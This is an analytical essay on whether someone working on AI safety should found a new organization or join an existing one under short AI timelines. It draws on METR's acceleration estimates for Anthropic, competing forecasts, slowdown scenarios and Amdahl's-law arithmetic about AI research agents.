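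The investigators tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which matches a simple calculation (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either the model was badly wrong or the new figure is too high. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, call their analysis of the model's error highly preliminary, and ask for corrections.

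The 1.9 figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. If AI still accounted for 80% of the speed-up, an estimate of 1.4 would mean that AI makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers.

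Outsiders cannot check most of the rest of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

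The writer Ramez Naam thinks the forecasts are much too fast. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. On real research work, AI completes far shorter tasks than the forecasts assume. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the AI Futures Project's original scenario predicted. Naam blames benchmarks that contain only tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leave out the messiness of ordinary work. He had little data from Anthropic, which had released less than OpenAI. METR's evidence comes from Anthropic, so METR and Naam could both be right about the companies they describe.

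Past forecasts mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they predicted within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

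OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. If that target slips in the same proportion, the date falls somewhere between March 2028 and the second half of 2030. That is a big assumption to make from 18 months of data. The break-even point for a founder who needs a year to set up is mid-2029, which is inside that range.

The most alarming predictions are outliers. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who focus on these risks mostly expect them to be a few years away. That is close to the 2.5-year break-even point, where founding and joining are worth about the same, so personal circumstances should matter more than the forecast.

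### What a slowdown would change

Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the group's August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Both assumptions were doubtful by late 2026, because Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported him.

A slowdown helps founding more than joining, because a founder has more effect per year once set-up is over. With a 70% chance of a one-year timeline and a 30% chance of a five-year timeline, joining is ahead by 1.95 to 1.8. If a slowdown adds a year to both timelines, founding rises to 3.3 and joining to 2.95. A delay of just under four months would make them equal.

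A prospective founder should therefore estimate the likelihood of a slowdown separately from how fast AI could advance. Someone who expects governments or companies to enforce a pause can accept every technical forecast in the table and still found an organization. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the call to slow down, so a founder shouldn't treat a pause as certain.

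### Two conclusions from the same premise

Hobbhahn cited short timelines as a reason to start more organizations, because he doubted that existing ones could multiply the field's size fast enough. Even with more time, he wouldn't want to rely on existing organizations alone.

Others have concluded that short timelines make slow projects worth less. One forum writer argued in early 2025 that anyone planning AI safety work should be able to explain how it would matter within the next few years. Another wrote that governance work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, American policy work on almost any timeline, and building up the field mainly on medium and long ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that reaching out to school and college students and backing candidates for junior political offices are both worth much less if the decisive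 year is 2027 than if it is 2035 or 2045.

The two sides mostly assume different timelines. In 2023 Hobbhahn was assuming up to ten years, long enough for an organization to spend a year on set-up and then train several rounds of newcomers. With one year left, his estimate of 2 to 20 capable people for every place falls towards 2, because the higher figure included people who first needed months of mentoring. If a training programme for those people were founded in 2027, its graduates would have little time to contribute, but a research group that hires only people who are ready could still be useful.

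Hobbhahn also argues against saving the field's money for the "end game". He thinks research on current systems, including evaluations and interpretability, already gives useful feedback. Even someone who wanted to spend more than half the budget in the last year would need experienced people to spend it on, and organizations have to train them beforehand. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* supports this conclusion with a simple mathematical model in which shorter timelines mean funders should spend faster on safety research. Faster grants would also shorten the time every founder needs to set up.

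Work done close to the critical period may count for more than earlier work, because researchers can study models that resemble the dangerous ones and companies will be making their most important decisions. If the last six months before the milestone count three times as much as other months, the break-even point for a founder with a one-year set-up falls from 2.5 years to 1.5, because the founder's larger yearly effect applies to the months that count most. But if the milestone arrives after 15 months, the founder has only three months to work after set-up, and founding is worth about 1.1 units while joining is worth 2.0.

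This calculation overstates the case for founding in one way, because a new organization may lack the access it needs in its first months. Anthropic has agreed to give six METR staff access to its premises and researchers similar to an employee's. A group founded in the same month would probably not get comparable access, so someone who wants to be inside an AI company when the decisions are made has a strong reason to join METR or the company itself.

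The answer also depends on how much a person's work can change the outcome under each timeline. In the example with a 70% chance of one year, all of founding's value comes from the five-year case. If work in the one-year case achieved only half as much, because it came too late to affect what companies do, the value of joining would fall from 1.95 to 1.69, below founding's 1.8. Forethought disputes the common view that short timelines always deserve priority. Someone who thinks a one-year case would be hopeless should plan for the longer one, even if it is less likely.

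Theoretical work can still be worth starting even if humans have no time to finish it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that once AIs can do research, people can hand them an unfinished agenda. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. This is a weaker argument for founding an organization, since writing down an agenda takes much less time than building a team. An employee with an unusual idea could write it up within a few months and wait to hire until it is clear that there is time.

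### What AI research agents change

AI that can do research work may reduce the number of people a founder needs. AI companies report large speedups from using AI, but their figures are hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project's August update collected several estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, and METR's November report added a much larger estimate for work in general.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Main weakness |
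|---|---|---|
| METR study of programmers | 1.04 to 1.2 times | People who expected AI to help were less likely to take part, so METR thinks the result is too low |
| Kokotajlo's estimate for coding in August 2026 | 2 times | A personal judgment that combines other sources |
| Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 | 4 times | Staff probably overestimate |
| Anthropic staff using its best unreleased model, reported in November 2026 | About 12 times | Informal polls and interviews |

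Even if Anthropic's staff are right about themselves, the company's progress has only about doubled. A standard formula, known as Amdahl's law, shows how both could be true. If AI makes a share *e* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − e) + e ÷ k)

Suppose a team of five spends 60% of its time on engineering and 40% on choosing questions, judging results and dealing with outsiders. If AI doubles engineering speed, the team works 1.4 times as fast overall. If AI makes engineering 12 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.05), or 2.2, so two or three people could do what five did before. However fast engineering becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 2.5, because the other tasks take as long as before. Those tasks would then fill nearly all of the team's time.

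The speed-up depends a lot on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's test suite when the results are easy to check. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, AI handles tasks only a half to a third as long as in METR's suite. So a model that could do ten-hour tasks in METR's suite with a 50% success rate could do easily checked tasks of about 200 hours, but ordinary company tasks of only three to five hours. A tiny organization will gain most if its work is easy to check, such as building tests or repeating published experiments, and less if its main work is deciding which risks matter.

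Smaller teams need less set-up. If a founder can skip two or three hires and save three months, the break-even point comes nine months earlier. A smaller team also takes fewer people away from other work. In the earlier example, founding was worth 1.0 units with four recruits who would each have produced 0.3 units elsewhere. If AI let the founder produce the same 2.2 units with one recruit, founding would be worth 1.9 units. But a smaller team weakens Hobbhahn's main argument for founding, because an organization of two creates few jobs for applicants whom other organizations reject.

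Existing organizations can use the same AI models, so some of these gains cancel out. If AI doubles the yearly effects of both founding and joining, the break-even point stays at 2.5 years. Founding gains an advantage only if AI shortens the time needed to set up or helps small teams more than large ones.

Someone inside a frontier AI company also gets the best models first. The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic came from unreleased models that outside organizations couldn't use. The forum writer who sorted out priorities in early 2025 recommended jobs at leading companies, expecting outsiders to have trouble contributing if companies kept their best models private. About a year later, when openly available models had moved closer to the best ones, a commenter disagreed and thought researchers inside the companies were mostly in a worse position to do research than those outside. The writer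 replied that access would still become much tighter as AI approached human level.

As engineering becomes cheaper, judgment about what to study is likely to become scarcer, at least for a while. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. But the AI Futures Project's August update cites preliminary results from the company P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at choosing promising research directions. Those tasks had answers that the testers could verify, so the result may not extend to questions such as which safety agenda deserves five years of work. Once a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, a company would by definition no longer need human researchers for their judgment.

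Access and trust may stay scarce longer than labor, because AI agents can't produce them on demand. The METR assessment that changed many forecasts took four people 11 weeks. A new group with excellent AI agents could have done that much work, but Anthropic would have had no reason to open its files to such a group. Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. That leaves an opening for a new organization that can work from public evidence or legally guaranteed access.
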